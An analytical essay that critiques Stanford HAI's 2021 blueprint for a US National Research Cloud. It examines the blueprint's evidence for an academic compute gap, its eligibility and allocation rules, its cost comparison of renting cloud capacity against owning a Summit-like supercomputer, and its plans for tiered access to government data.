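# Stanford HAI's Blueprint for a National Research Cloud and Its Influence on the NAIRR Task Force

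## Where did the blueprint come from, and what gap did it find?

*Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021) is a white paper commissioned by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Daniel Ho, Jennifer King, Russell Wald and Christopher Wan of Stanford produced it with students at Stanford Law School. The paper, whose subtitle calls it a blueprint, describes a National Research Cloud (NRC) through which the US government would give academic researchers computing power and government data for work on artificial intelligence.

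Computing power, or compute, comes mostly from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Training a large AI model can use thousands of them for weeks, which a few companies can pay for but most universities cannot. Data is also hard to get, because technology firms and government agencies hold the largest collections. Congress took up the idea of a national research cloud under a different name, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and in January 2021 it created a task force to plan one. Stanford had lobbied for the task force and wrote the blueprint to help with its work.

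### From a letter to a law

Wald, then HAI's director of policy, dates the idea to October 2019, when HAI's co-directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, proposed a public cloud that would use federal datasets. Later that year, he recalls in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National AI Research Resource* (2021), they began asking other universities about their computing needs. They announced the proposal on 28 March 2020 in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020). The presidents and provosts of 22 universities, including Stanford, had agreed to sign a joint letter of support to the President and Congress. Li and Etchemendy asked for a task force drawn from academia, government and industry. As an example of the problem, they cited Meena, a chatbot that had cost Google nearly $1.5 million in compute to train.

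It is not clear when, or how formally, the letter went out. Li and Etchemendy wrote in the announcement that they had "decided to hold off on issuing the joint letter" because university leaders were busy with the pandemic, but Ho and his co-authors wrote a year and a half later that HAI had published it that same month. Some version reached the trade press, since ExecutiveGov's *Stanford University Asks Govt to Create Joint Research Cloud* quotes from it. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Stanford Proposes Creation of National AI Research Cloud*, the letter made only a few recommendations.

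The idea quickly gained powerful supporters. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, included it in its first recommendations in March 2020. By the end of June, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020), Amazon's cloud division, Google and Mozilla were supporting a bill to set up the task force. Amazon and Google both sell cloud computing, which a national programme might well buy.

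Congress passed the bill as part of the annual defense authorization act, and it became law on 1 January 2021. The text is now in Title 15 (Commerce and Trade) of the US Code. Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), working with the White House science office, to appoint 12 technical experts: four from government, four from universities and four from private organisations. The experts had to investigate the "feasibility and advisability" of a NAIRR and draw up a roadmap for one, so whether to build it was formally still undecided. The roadmap had to cover ownership, governance, computing, barriers to the use of government data, security, privacy and civil liberties, and long-term funding. An interim report was due within 12 months of the last appointment, and a final report six months after that.

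The law defines the NAIRR as a system that gives "researchers and students across scientific fields and disciplines" access to compute, along with publicly available, AI-ready datasets from government and elsewhere, and a research environment with educational tools and user support. The blueprint differs somewhat on data and students. Three of its nine chapters deal mainly with access to government data, much of which is restricted rather than publicly available. It is also more cautious than Congress about students, and would admit them mostly through the faculty they work with.

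### The course, the authors and their interests

HAI started work before the task force had any members. By February 2021 the law school was offering "Creating a National Research Cloud", a policy practicum in which students research a live policy problem for a real audience. In Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021), Wald looked forward to handing the task force a report and telling its members, "We just made your job significantly easier". Thirteen students from law, business and engineering worked on the project over two academic quarters. They studied existing computing and data programmes and interviewed officials, computer scientists and privacy lawyers. The White House named the task force on 10 June 2021, the authors held a feedback session on 5 August, and the blueprint came out in October. HAI also submitted it in response to the federal request for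 public comment on the NAIRR.

Ho, a professor of law and political science, was an associate director of HAI and ran Stanford's RegLab, which studies regulation and governance. King, who had a doctorate in information science, was HAI's privacy and data policy fellow. Wald had represented Stanford in government affairs since 2013 and later became HAI's executive director. Wan, the course's teaching assistant, was a law and business student who had worked as a software engineer at Facebook and as a venture investor.

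The blueprint includes unusually full disclosures near the front. Stanford lobbied for the task force law. Wald built the coalition of universities, civil society groups and companies that supported it, and lobbied Congress himself. Li, a guest lecturer in the course, sat on the task force. HAI received money and cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and one smaller AI company. Ho's lab had used cloud credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and King had received research gifts from Mozilla, Facebook and Accenture in an earlier post. Ho and colleagues also state that they asked many stakeholders for feedback, but that "no HAI donors, corporations, or other stakeholders had any involvement" in the research and production.

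How reassuring that is depends on whether feedback counts as involvement. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is listed among the guest lecturers and interviewees. Staff from IBM and OpenAI attended the August session, as did people from Microsoft who asked not to be named. Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI are three of HAI's six corporate funders. Still, there is little sign that donors swayed the conclusions. The Blueprint argues at length that renting from commercial clouds would cost the government more in the long run than owning machines, which goes against the commercial interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

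Stanford's stake seems the more serious problem. The university had already campaigned for the resource whose merits the blueprint was assessing, and Etchemendy, who had proposed it with Li, reviewed the whole draft. Li belonged to both Stanford and the task force. In a July 2021 opinion piece for The Hill, she described the task force's assignment as drafting a framework for a "National Research Cloud", which is Stanford's name for the resource and does not appear in the statute. Ho and colleagues then cited the piece to support their claim that basic AI research was losing people.

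### The evidence for a gap

In the blueprint, Ho and colleagues put the cost of training AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program from Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind, at more than $25 million. They compare this with the entire 2019 budget of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, one of the leading academic groups in the field, which was $90 million. Training that one program would have used more than a quarter of the institute's budget.

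But the $25 million was an estimate of the value of AlphaGo Zero's hardware, not the cost of training it. The blueprint's source is a 2017 Nature news story, *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, which attributes the estimate to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The hardware could be used again after the project. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, and if the chips last three years, 40 days of their use comes to roughly $0.9 million, before electricity, staff and any earlier trial runs. David Silver, who led the work, drew the opposite lesson from the blueprint's, that "algorithms matter much more than either computing or data available". Li had used a better example in *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, where she cited an estimate of $5 million to $10 million in compute for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and wrote that no US university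 had ready access to computing on that scale.

The comparison of budgets has a similar flaw. Ho and colleagues compared the $973 million federal budget for non-defense AI research in 2020 with the $80 billion that five technology companies spent on research and development in 2018, which is about 82 times as much. They took the comparison from the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Cementing American Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, which states that the company figure covers research of every kind, because the firms do not report AI separately. It also gives about $4 billion for unclassified defense AI research, which the blueprint leaves out. Adding that to the federal figure lowers the multiple to about 16, and the company figure still includes everything from phones to warehouse robots. The gap in AI spending may well have been enormous, but these figures don't show how large it was.

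The chapter also cites a list of 15 well-known AI breakthroughs from 2012 to 2018, which OpenAI had compiled to show how fast the use of compute was growing. Companies produced 11 of them and universities four. All four university results were among the seven from before 2015, and the last was Oxford's image-recognition program VGG in 2014. The eight from 2015 on all came from companies. This is the best evidence in the chapter for a change over time. But the list is short and OpenAI chose the results with computing in mind, so it shows who was running the biggest experiments rather than who was doing the important work. Ho and colleagues accept that academics went on making important contributions to less compute-intensive problems.

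The blueprint also describes a shift of new AI PhDs in North America toward industry. In 2011 they were about as likely to go into universities as into industry. A decade later, according to the blueprint, two-thirds went into industry and fewer than a quarter into academia. These figures come from the AI Index, an annual statistical report that HAI also publishes. Scarce compute is one possible reason for the shift, and pay is another. The blueprint notes that companies were offering much higher pay than universities could.

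The last part of the gap is between rich universities and the rest. Ho and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, who found that large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities published five times as many papers per AI conference as universities ranked between 200 and 500. Companies also collaborated six times as often with the top 50 as with universities ranked 301 to 500. The blueprint calls this a "compute divide", but Ahmed and Wahed counted papers and partnerships. Leading universities have more staff and money and are better known, so they would publish more even if everyone had the same computing power.

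All of these are proxies. The chapter gives no figures for how many GPUs American academics could use in 2021, how long they waited for them, or how much research they dropped for lack of them. The Blueprint more or less concedes this in the next chapter, where it recommends "an in-depth study of the anticipated computing needs" before anyone fixes the size of the basic allotment. It also expects that allotment to satisfy the great majority of researchers, which seems inconsistent with a case that rests on AlphaGo Zero. If most academics need only a modest amount of compute, the cost of the largest training runs is weak evidence of what most of them lack.

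### Two reasons to act

Ho and colleagues give an efficiency rationale and a distributive one. The first is the standard economic case for public science. Basic research has positive externalities, meaning it benefits people other than those who pay for it, and some of those benefits arrive decades later, so companies do less of it than is best for society. Radar, the internet and GPS all grew out of federal support, and the blueprint cites an estimate by the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers that each dollar spent on innovation returns at least $4 on average. It also cites a finding that 82% of the algorithms in use today came from nonprofits and universities with government backing.

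None of this evidence is specific to compute. The $4 is an average over innovation as a whole, and the 82% comes from a study of the algorithms behind business computing in general. The argument holds only if a shortage of compute is what holds academics back, and if they would use any extra on work that companies neglect. The blueprint's one worked example is RoseTTAFold, an open-source rival to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists led by a group at the University of Washington built it after DeepMind announced AlphaFold. The example illustrates why public research is worth having, but the scientists did the work without a National Research Cloud.

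The distributive argument is about who gets to take part. In Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research*, Etchemendy said that "If you're at a college in a state like Kansas," the research was impossible. Ho and colleagues add that five metropolitan areas accounted for 90% of the growth in innovation jobs between 2005 and 2017, and that a wider set of researchers would ask a wider set of questions, including about bias and accountability. This argument doesn't depend on universities keeping up with Google, but it points to a different policy. A government interested only in breakthroughs might give a great deal of compute to a few strong laboratories, whereas widening access would mean spreading it thinly. The blueprint never really says which goal should take priority.

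The Blueprint lists several objections. AI may be less important to the economy than its promoters expect; public money may strengthen the cloud companies; more computing means more energy use (training GPT-3 emitted about 552 tons of carbon dioxide by one estimate); and some critics think AI is too risky to advance at all. The Blueprint says these worries shaped its design, in its ethical reviews and its gradual approach to investment. But it adopts the premise of the task force law, that the country must lead in AI and that leading requires wider access to compute and data. Stanford had lobbied for that law, so relying on it is somewhat circular. The task force came to accept the diagnosis, and its plan, *NAIRR TF Final Report 2023* (2023), describes an "access divide" that narrows the range of people and ideas in the field.

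### How large the gap is now

Industry's dominance is now close to total at the frontier. Of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies made 87, universities made one, five were collaborations between the two, and two came from elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count, and like OpenAI's list of breakthroughs, it measures output. But the shift toward industry is hard to dispute. Meanwhile, the world's stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

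There is now also some direct evidence on access, which the blueprint lacked. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which academics working on AI typically had about four GPUs available at once, and 85% reported having no money for cloud computing. Four GPUs are enough to adapt or test a modest model but far too few to train a large one. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites a survey in which 66% of scientists rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower, and only 10% had state-of-the-art hardware. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) identifies unequal access to compute as a main driver of the divide in AI research, most visibly between large companies and academic laboratories.

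It is less clear whether more computing would lead to better science. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing had more citations, but there was no strong correlation between computing and whether the work came from a university or a company. That is surprising if the academic gap is as wide as the other figures suggest. Selection may explain part of it, because researchers who gave up for lack of GPUs published nothing to count. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers at leading language-processing conferences, reports a more sceptical finding in its title.

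The brain drain also looks different. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, these graduates went into academia instead of industry. Companies were pulling further ahead in large models during the same period. If scarce compute had been the main reason people left universities, more graduates should have gone into industry, so pay and the job market probably mattered more than the blueprint allowed.

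The evidence on inequality between universities is better than it was in 2021. Allen and Taufer compared 2024 computing research spending at R1 universities, the category with the most research activity. The median was $6.1 million in states that qualify for a special NSF programme to build research capacity and $14.9 million in other states. Shared national machines have not eliminated inequality in access to computing. Between 2014 and 2023, R1 researchers made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Some of that is expected, since R1 universities employ a large share of the people who want such machines. But researchers at poorer institutions also have less time and administrative help to apply for these resources.

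## How did it propose to supply computing power?

Ho and colleagues wanted most academics to get computing time without competing for it, which would spare poorly staffed universities much of the work of applying. In the blueprint's second chapter, they work out who could use the National Research Cloud, how it would divide computing power among users, and whether the government should own the machines or rent them from companies such as Amazon.

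### Who could use it

The NRC would start with principal investigators (PIs) at US colleges and universities, who are researchers certified by their university to lead funded projects. Most are faculty members, but the rules vary. MIT includes full-time researchers, whom it classes as staff, and some universities grant PI status for a single project. Federal agencies already rely on PI status when they award research grants, so the NRC could use it from the first day without vetting anyone itself.

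Ho and colleagues considered a narrower rule that would admit only faculty who specialise in AI. These specialists know the equipment and need little training. But they are few, and most work at a small number of universities that are already more likely to have large machines, so the rule would hardly have widened access. It would also have excluded people in other fields who were beginning to use AI, and required someone to decide what counts as AI research.

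The PI rule also excludes some researchers. In 2013, just under 60,000 of more than 200,000 academic researchers were not full-time faculty, and many of them may not have qualified. They could still use the NRC by joining a PI's project, but a junior researcher's access would then depend on a senior researcher's interests, which fits poorly with the programme's aim of bringing new voices into the field. Ho and colleagues accept that PIs may be less diverse than researchers in general and suggest widening eligibility later.

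Students would mostly get access the same way, through faculty. The country had nearly 20 million college students, and the blueprint expressed doubt that a new service could cope with them all. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, already offered 30 free hours of GPU time a week, though 15% of its users needed more. The blueprint proposed a separate educational programme for students, to follow once it was clear how much computing the NRC's researchers needed.

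The Blueprint would have excluded businesses. The United States had more than 31 million small businesses, and if they were eligible, the NRC would have had to decide which of them did research and stop larger firms from gaining access through spin-offs. Ho and colleagues also argue that commercialisation was not the part of American AI that was in trouble. Their reading of the law was open to dispute, since one of the bill's sponsors had wanted the resource to serve "developers" and "entrepreneurs". The task force later defined eligibility more broadly.

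### How to share it out

The NRC could have run its own grant competition, with reviewers who understood AI and could pick the best projects, but reviewing proposals would have taken a lot of labour. The NSF already needed nearly 240,000 reviews a year for its existing grants, and a typical proposal took about ten months. The NRC could also have given each university a block of credits in proportion to its eligible researchers and let it divide them up. That would have been easy to administer, but the NRC would have had little knowledge of, or control over, who used its compute.

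The Blueprint proposed giving every principal investigator a standard base level of computing power without competitive review, and holding a merit competition for those who needed more. NRC staff and an outside board of faculty would judge the larger requests, and nobody with a financial interest in a supplier could serve as a reviewer.

The Blueprint borrowed this design from two existing services. Compute Canada, which ran shared machines for about 16,000 researchers, gave every principal investigator some access automatically and awarded more to about 15% of them in an annual competition. In 2021, 80 volunteer reviewers assessed about 650 applications in five months. XSEDE, an NSF-funded network of American supercomputing centres, offered small "startup" allocations, usually within two weeks, to researchers who submitted a project abstract and a CV. Larger requests needed a detailed plan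 and evidence that the code ran efficiently, and a committee considered them every quarter. XSEDE also had more than 700 "campus champions", local staff who helped their colleagues use the system. This help may matter as much as the allocation to people who have never used a large machine.

The Canadian precedent is weaker than it looks, though. In one place the blueprint describes Compute Canada's automatic access as a preset amount of credit, but its case study describes an allocation without priority in the scheduler, the software that decides whose job runs next. Researchers therefore had to queue, probably for a long time, since Compute Canada estimated that it met only about 55% of the demand for ordinary processor time in 2018. A shared machine can take on any number of users if they are willing to wait, but with commercial cloud credits the government has to pay for every hour someone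 uses. If the NRC began with rented computing, as the blueprint recommended, it would need a fixed allotment per person and a budget to cover it.

The blueprint doesn't specify how much computing power each researcher would get, but a rough calculation suggests the share might be small. Summit, the government supercomputer used in its cost estimates, has 27,648 GPUs. Divided equally among the roughly 140,000 full-time faculty in the 2013 count, that is one GPU per person for about ten weeks a year. Most faculty would never request access, so those who did would get more. Even so, AI academics in the 2024 survey typically had four GPUs at once. Base-level access on this scale would help researchers who had no GPUs but do little for those who wanted to train large models.

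### Renting first, then trying ownership

Ho and colleagues call the choice of machines the "make-or-buy" decision, and they recommend doing both. The government would immediately buy cloud credits for researchers while funding a pilot of a publicly owned system. The pilot's results would help decide which to rely on in the long run.

The main argument for renting is speed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had data centres, and many researchers already used their software. A new supercomputer takes about two years to build, plus the time needed to choose a contractor, and such projects often run late. A rented service can also grow or shrink with demand, and its users can move to newer chips as the companies install them. However, the Blueprint warns that a shortage of GPUs could delay a rented service too.

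The Blueprint modeled this part of its plan on CloudBank. The NSF set up CloudBank with three universities, led by the University of California San Diego, to give researchers a single portal for spending grant money with the cloud company they preferred. CloudBank negotiated bulk discounts and charged no overhead. But researchers had to request its credits when they applied for certain NSF grants, so they received credits only if they won a competition. The NRC could buy computing the same way, but it would have to separate the credits from the grants before it could offer base-level access.

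Ownership would give the government more control. It could design a system for AI research, and no company could suddenly withdraw software that users depended on. The Energy Department had plenty of experience and at the time owned two of the world's three fastest supercomputers. But nobody had shown that a public machine could be as easy to use as a commercial cloud for so many people, many of them beginners. This is the main reason the Blueprint recommended a pilot before anything larger.

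### Would owning be cheaper?

Ho and colleagues cite several studies in which universities paid much less for their own machines than they would have paid Amazon. At Purdue, Amazon's cloud would have cost 2.73 times as much over five years, and Google's and Microsoft's would have cost even more. Indiana University spent about $10.1 million on a supercomputer, while three years of reserved time at Amazon would have cost $24.9 million. The gap was widest at Virginia Tech, where five years of computing cost $15.5 million on its own machines and would have cost $136.3 million at Amazon. In 2016, Compute Canada estimated that the cloud would cost four to ten times as much as its own machines. It explained that commercial customers need a service that is always available, whereas academics can accept less availability in return for more computing.

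The ratios vary so much partly because the studies count different things. Purdue's study leaves out staff, on the grounds that a university needs them either way. Virginia Tech's leaves out support scientists and the cost of moving data, and applies only to that university's mix of work.

In an appendix, the Blueprint makes its own comparison on a national scale. It estimates the cost of Summit, which IBM built for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, from the Energy Department's 2014 request for bids. The request allowed up to $155 million for construction and implied about $15 million for special engineering and another $15 million for five years of maintenance. With interest, the total is about $192 million, close to the $200 million that newspapers reported.

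The Blueprint then prices the same number and type of GPUs as the Summit supercomputer at Amazon, which would mean renting 3,456 machines with eight GPUs each. At Amazon's lowest published rates, five years of constant use would cost about $1.6 billion. A 10% discount, which one major university had negotiated, would reduce that to $1.44 billion, or 7.5 times the cost of Summit. The government would need a discount of 88% to match Summit's cost.

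The Blueprint also considers uneven demand, since a cloud customer can stop paying when the machines are idle. In this scenario, researchers use all the GPUs for 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, and none at other times. Amazon still costs 2.8 times as much as Summit. The Blueprint bases this pattern on an assumption that GPUs sit idle 30% of the time, but 42 hours of use is only a quarter of a week. The scenario therefore favors renting much more than 30% idle time would.

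The larger problem is that Amazon's price includes electricity, cooling, buildings and technicians, while the Summit figure covers construction and maintenance but leaves out most of those other costs. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some costs, and write in a note that they could not find good estimates for electricity and cooling.

Elsewhere in the chapter, the blueprint reports that Oak Ridge's computing facility requested $225 million for 2021 to operate all its systems, but it doesn't add this to the cost of Summit. Adding five years at that rate would bring the public total to about $1.3 billion, and Amazon would then cost only 1.1 times as much. The $1.3 billion is an upper bound on the cost of owning, because the request covered much more than Summit.

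The Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2021 Congressional Budget Justification* (2020) partly shows what else the money covered. The $225 million was actually the amount Congress had provided for 2020, and the request for 2021 was $220 million. The funding paid for power, space, staff, user support, lease payments on computers, and preparations for Frontier, the much faster machine that would follow Summit. The lease payments may include part of Summit's purchase price, so adding that price to the $225 million probably counts some money twice.

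The department wanted $370 million for Oak Ridge and its sister facility at Argonne National Laboratory, including $270 million for its programme to build the next generation of machines. So at most $100 million a year of Oak Ridge's money was for anything else. If none of the programme's money was spent on running Summit, five years of ownership would have cost at most about $692 million. The table shows these possibilities alongside the original comparison, and only its first row comes from the blueprint.

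| Yearly running costs added to Summit | Five-year cost of owning | Cost of renting, constant use | Cost of renting, uneven use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $192 million | 7.5 times as much | 2.8 times as much |
| $100 million | $692 million | 2.1 times as much | 0.8 times as much |
| $220 million | $1.29 billion | 1.1 times as much | 0.4 times as much |

Owning is cheaper in every row if the machine is in constant use, but if use is uneven, renting becomes cheaper once Summit's running costs pass about $69 million a year. The choice therefore depends heavily on how busy a public machine would be, and the evidence suggests it would be very busy. According to the Department of Energy, requests for time at its general-purpose computing centre in Berkeley exceeded capacity by a factor of three to ten, and demand for the main allocation programme at Oak Ridge and Argonne was more than double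 the supply.

The comparison also omits several factors that could change the result. The government might negotiate a better discount than one university did, and hardware and prices would change over five years. But federal security rules tend to raise the price of cloud services, and the comparison leaves out most of the cost of storage, for which Compute Canada had found the cloud 40 times as expensive. Some of Oak Ridge's spending was on user support, which a rented service would need too. Owning a heavily used machine would probably have been cheaper, perhaps by half, but the 7.5 figure greatly exaggerates the saving.

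Summit may also be the wrong comparison. Oak Ridge served about 1,450 users, most of them with very large problems. The Berkeley centre served about 7,500 on a budget request of $85 million, or roughly $11,000 per user, including lease payments on its computers. A service that promised a modest allotment to every PI would have been more like Berkeley than Oak Ridge.

### Public money and the cloud companies

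Some critics opposed renting computing power at all. In a response to the task force, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, argued that the NRC would strengthen the companies whose dominance it was supposed to offset. They saw no way to build a large enough resource in the short or medium term without the big technology platforms. These companies supply the software and working environment as well as the processors, so researchers who train on a commercial cloud learn to do AI in the way that suits its owner. The institutes added that the money would make the companies harder to regulate, just as the Biden administration was trying to curb their power.

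Etchemendy, of Stanford HAI, had told the journal Science that it would be "a huge mistake" to build something like a supercomputer centre, because it would be obsolete within a few years. Yet the blueprint, which his institute commissioned, recommends piloting a similar system. Its notes also contain some evidence against his claim. Oak Ridge and Argonne each ran an earlier supercomputer for seven years, and at the end the two would still have ranked about 19th and 29th in the world. However, those rankings measure general scientific computing, and AI chips may become obsolete faster.

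Ho and colleagues argue that private industry would be involved whatever the government did. A fully public system would need sophisticated chips, which come from a few large firms, and probably a big contractor to assemble it. It would also take years to build, and researchers needed help sooner.

The reply is right about the timing, but it treats buying and renting as if they were the same. When the government buys a supercomputer, it pays the manufacturer and then controls the machine, whereas if it rents, it keeps paying and its researchers come to rely on the provider's software. The Blueprint counts researchers' familiarity with commercial software among the advantages of renting, but this is the dependence that worries the critics. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, however, overstate their case when they rule out any real alternative, since IBM built Summit and a national laboratory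 ran it without Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

The institutes also wanted the task force to recommend against shared computing altogether. They would have spent the money on scholarships for underrepresented students and on research into AI's effects by lawyers, anthropologists, historians and community groups, most of whom don't need GPUs. This objection challenges the blueprint's diagnosis, so a better deal from Amazon would not resolve it. Ho and colleagues' best response is that outsiders need compute to examine large models for bias and privacy violations, which the critics want done. That supports a shared resource that can accommodate such audits, but it doesn't show that compute is the best use of additional money.

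The Blueprint concedes in its introduction that the NRC would not categorically prevent or shift the centralisation of power in the technology industry, and that antitrust deserves policy proposals of its own. The plan's answer to worries about dependence on the cloud companies is the publicly owned pilot, but the chapter gives no budget or deadline for it.

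## How did it propose to open government data, and who would run the service?

Ho and colleagues wanted the National Research Cloud to provide both computing power and government data, and they argue that researchers need the two together. A supercomputer is little use without data, and agencies rarely release sensitive records unless researchers have a secure place to analyse them. Google Earth Engine had already shown the appeal of combining the two by linking a large collection of satellite images to Google's cloud computers.

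Satellite images are also the best evidence that government data is valuable. The US government used to charge about $600 for a Landsat satellite image, as Ho recalls in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National Research Cloud* (2021). It made the images free in 2008, and by one estimate the economic benefits are $3 billion to $4 billion a year. But the images raised few privacy problems, so their release is a poor guide to how hard it would be to release health records.

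Ho and colleagues proposed leaving the sharing of private data to other sites, such as Harvard Dataverse, where researchers could already share it. If the NRC hosted it too, staff would have to settle licences and look for copyright violations, and YouTube had spent more than $60 million on its automated system for finding such violations. Researchers could still analyse their own datasets on the NRC if they certified that they had the rights to them.

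### Why the data was hard to get

The federal government has no central store of data, so researchers had to approach each agency and negotiate a data-use agreement, a contract limiting how they could use the data and for how long. The agency that runs Medicare had a central office for such requests, while the housing and education departments left them to separate units with their own lawyers. University negotiators complained of "bureaucratic hot potato". Agencies usually shared nothing, and when they did share data, it was often because the researcher knew an official willing to push the request through. Some agencies also made researchers work on site or capped their computation, a serious handicap in machine learning.

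New legal powers had not solved the problem of getting agencies to share data. A 1988 law requires federal law enforcement agencies to report crime data to the FBI, but apparently none had done so. The Census Bureau must try to obtain records from other agencies, but they can refuse. According to Ho and colleagues, agencies feared blame for a leak, and about half of those in one survey cited a lack of money or suitable staff as their most critical barrier. The NRC would therefore have to give agencies a reason to cooperate as well as a simpler procedure.

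### How tiered access would work

Under tiered access, more sensitive data requires more approvals and stricter controls. Ho and colleagues started from FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, which has three levels based on the harm a breach could do. The low level requires 125 security controls and covers data intended for the public. The moderate level requires 325 and covers non-public information, such as personal details. The high level requires 421 and covers areas such as health care and law enforcement, where a breach could be catastrophic. Certification could cost a cloud provider $365,000 to $865,000. The NRC's staff would handle compliance so that agencies and universities didn't have to.

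FedRAMP covers the security of the system that holds the data. It doesn't settle which researchers may use the data, or stop an authorised researcher from identifying someone by combining two datasets. For that, the Blueprint drew on the Five Safes, a framework used by the UK Data Service and several American programmes. Under this framework, a data holder considers how easily the records could identify someone (data), what the research is for (project), who will do it (people), where they will work (setting) and what they will take away (outputs). Strict controls on one part can allow more freedom on another, so trusted researchers in a secure setting might see more detailed records.

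Under the Blueprint, the treatment of datasets could vary widely. Ocean measurements from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, for example, contain nothing about individuals, so they would go in the lowest tier. Any PI registered with the NRC could use them without submitting a project for approval, and could analyse them with the base-level allotment of computing power.

Health records from the Department of Veterans Affairs would be in a high tier. A principal investigator would have to propose a specific project, explain its ethical impact and, where the rules on human subjects applied, get approval from a university review board. The proposal would then go to a data steward, a department official responsible for requests to use that dataset. The researchers might also need special training, citizenship or a security clearance, and might get only one restricted dataset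 at a time. They would work in a secure online environment run by the NRC, and anyone who broke the rules could lose access or face prosecution.

The system of stewards came from the Coleridge Initiative, a nonprofit whose secure platform held more than 100 datasets from 50 agencies. By default, researchers using the platform had to submit all their code and results for review before exporting anything. But the platform was certified only to FedRAMP's moderate level, so it was not a precedent for the most sensitive health records. A common form and a single portal would save researchers a lot of work, but the stewards would keep much of the old system in place, and a cautious agency could still reject every project.

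### Safe rooms and privacy technology

For research that needs detailed records, Ho and colleagues suggested virtual data safe rooms, monitored online environments where researchers can analyse records remotely. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, already used virtual machines that blocked all outbound connections. The agency that runs Medicare also gave researchers remote access to approved files.

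The Census Bureau used physical rooms instead, which the Blueprint considered a poor model for a national service. Approval took at least six months and required a security clearance. Applicants had to be citizens or have lived in the United States for three years, and approved researchers had to travel to the room. Each agency with data there also had its own review process. Some of these restrictions came from laws specific to the Census Bureau, so the NRC could avoid them by operating outside the bureau.

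A safe room doesn't remove every risk, because an AI model can reveal details of its training data. Checking whether a model is safe to export is harder than checking a table of averages. Ho and colleagues suggested limiting who could receive such models and supporting researchers who try to break privacy protections, but they didn't set a standard that a reviewer could apply.

The Blueprint also considered ways of altering the data itself. Differential privacy adds random noise to data or results, with a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person. Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Either method could persuade a nervous agency to share data, but could also damage the research. Noise makes results less accurate and can hide whether a model treats a small minority unfairly. Synthetic data usually preserves only the relationships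 that its makers built in, so it may be useless for finding unexpected ones. Developers also improve models by studying the cases they get wrong, which is difficult if they can't see the real records.

The Blueprint treated access rules as the main protection and technical methods as an extra one. The agency supplying a dataset and the NRC's staff would choose a method for it based on the data's sensitivity, the accuracy researchers needed and the effect on small groups. This approach was sensible for a service also meant to help outsiders test AI systems for bias.

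### What to release first, and what agencies would get

Ho and colleagues advised starting with low- to moderate-risk data that was valuable but inconvenient to use, especially from agencies with experience of sharing. Their candidates included NASA's planetary data, labour statistics and federal court records. The court records, for example, were already public but hard to obtain in bulk. Tax and veterans' records would wait for the tiered system. Starting with lower-risk data would have let the NRC show results early, but it would have delayed some of the data that made the proposal distinctive.

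An agency that provided valuable, previously unreleased data would receive subsidised computing power for its staff in return. Nearly half of federal agencies had experimented with AI, but they often lacked the equipment to go further. The NRC would also train agency employees and help agencies modernise their data.

Some evidence suggests that reassurance and benefits can persuade agencies to share data. When the Census Bureau asked states for food stamp and welfare records, some agreed only after federal lawyers confirmed that sharing was legal and the states saw that the research could help them run their programmes. Whether computing power would be enough of a reward is less certain, since agencies could already buy it from cloud companies. The offer could also give attackers a new way to reach agencies' own systems through the NRC, which Ho and colleagues counted among the biggest security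 risks.

### The Privacy Act argument

Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 after the Watergate scandal, amid fears that the government would build a central database on its citizens. Ho and colleagues' two main conclusions from the act were that the NRC should not be a federal agency and that the data that agencies gave it should not identify anyone.

The Blueprint's argument against making the NRC a federal agency begins with the Privacy Act's limits on record matching, in which agencies compare their files on the same people. A matching programme needs a written agreement that explains its purpose and legal basis, and the agreement lasts 18 months unless the agencies renew it. The Blueprint argues that if the NRC were an agency, other agencies would face these limits when they sent it data. The limits might not apply if the NRC were outside the government and federal employees could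 use only their own agency's data there.

The argument is weak where it claims that the limits would cover research. Under the Privacy Act, a matching programme is a comparison of records that is done to check people's eligibility for federal benefits or recover debts from those benefits, or that uses federal personnel or payroll records. The definition excludes matches for research or statistics if nobody may use the specific data to make decisions about particular people's rights, benefits or privileges. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, a Congressional Research Service report by Ortiz (2022), also lists research and statistics among the exceptions. Most of the NRC's work would probably have qualified for the exclusion, even at a new agency. Ho and colleagues cite the exclusion in a note, but only in connection with the meaning of "statistical purpose".

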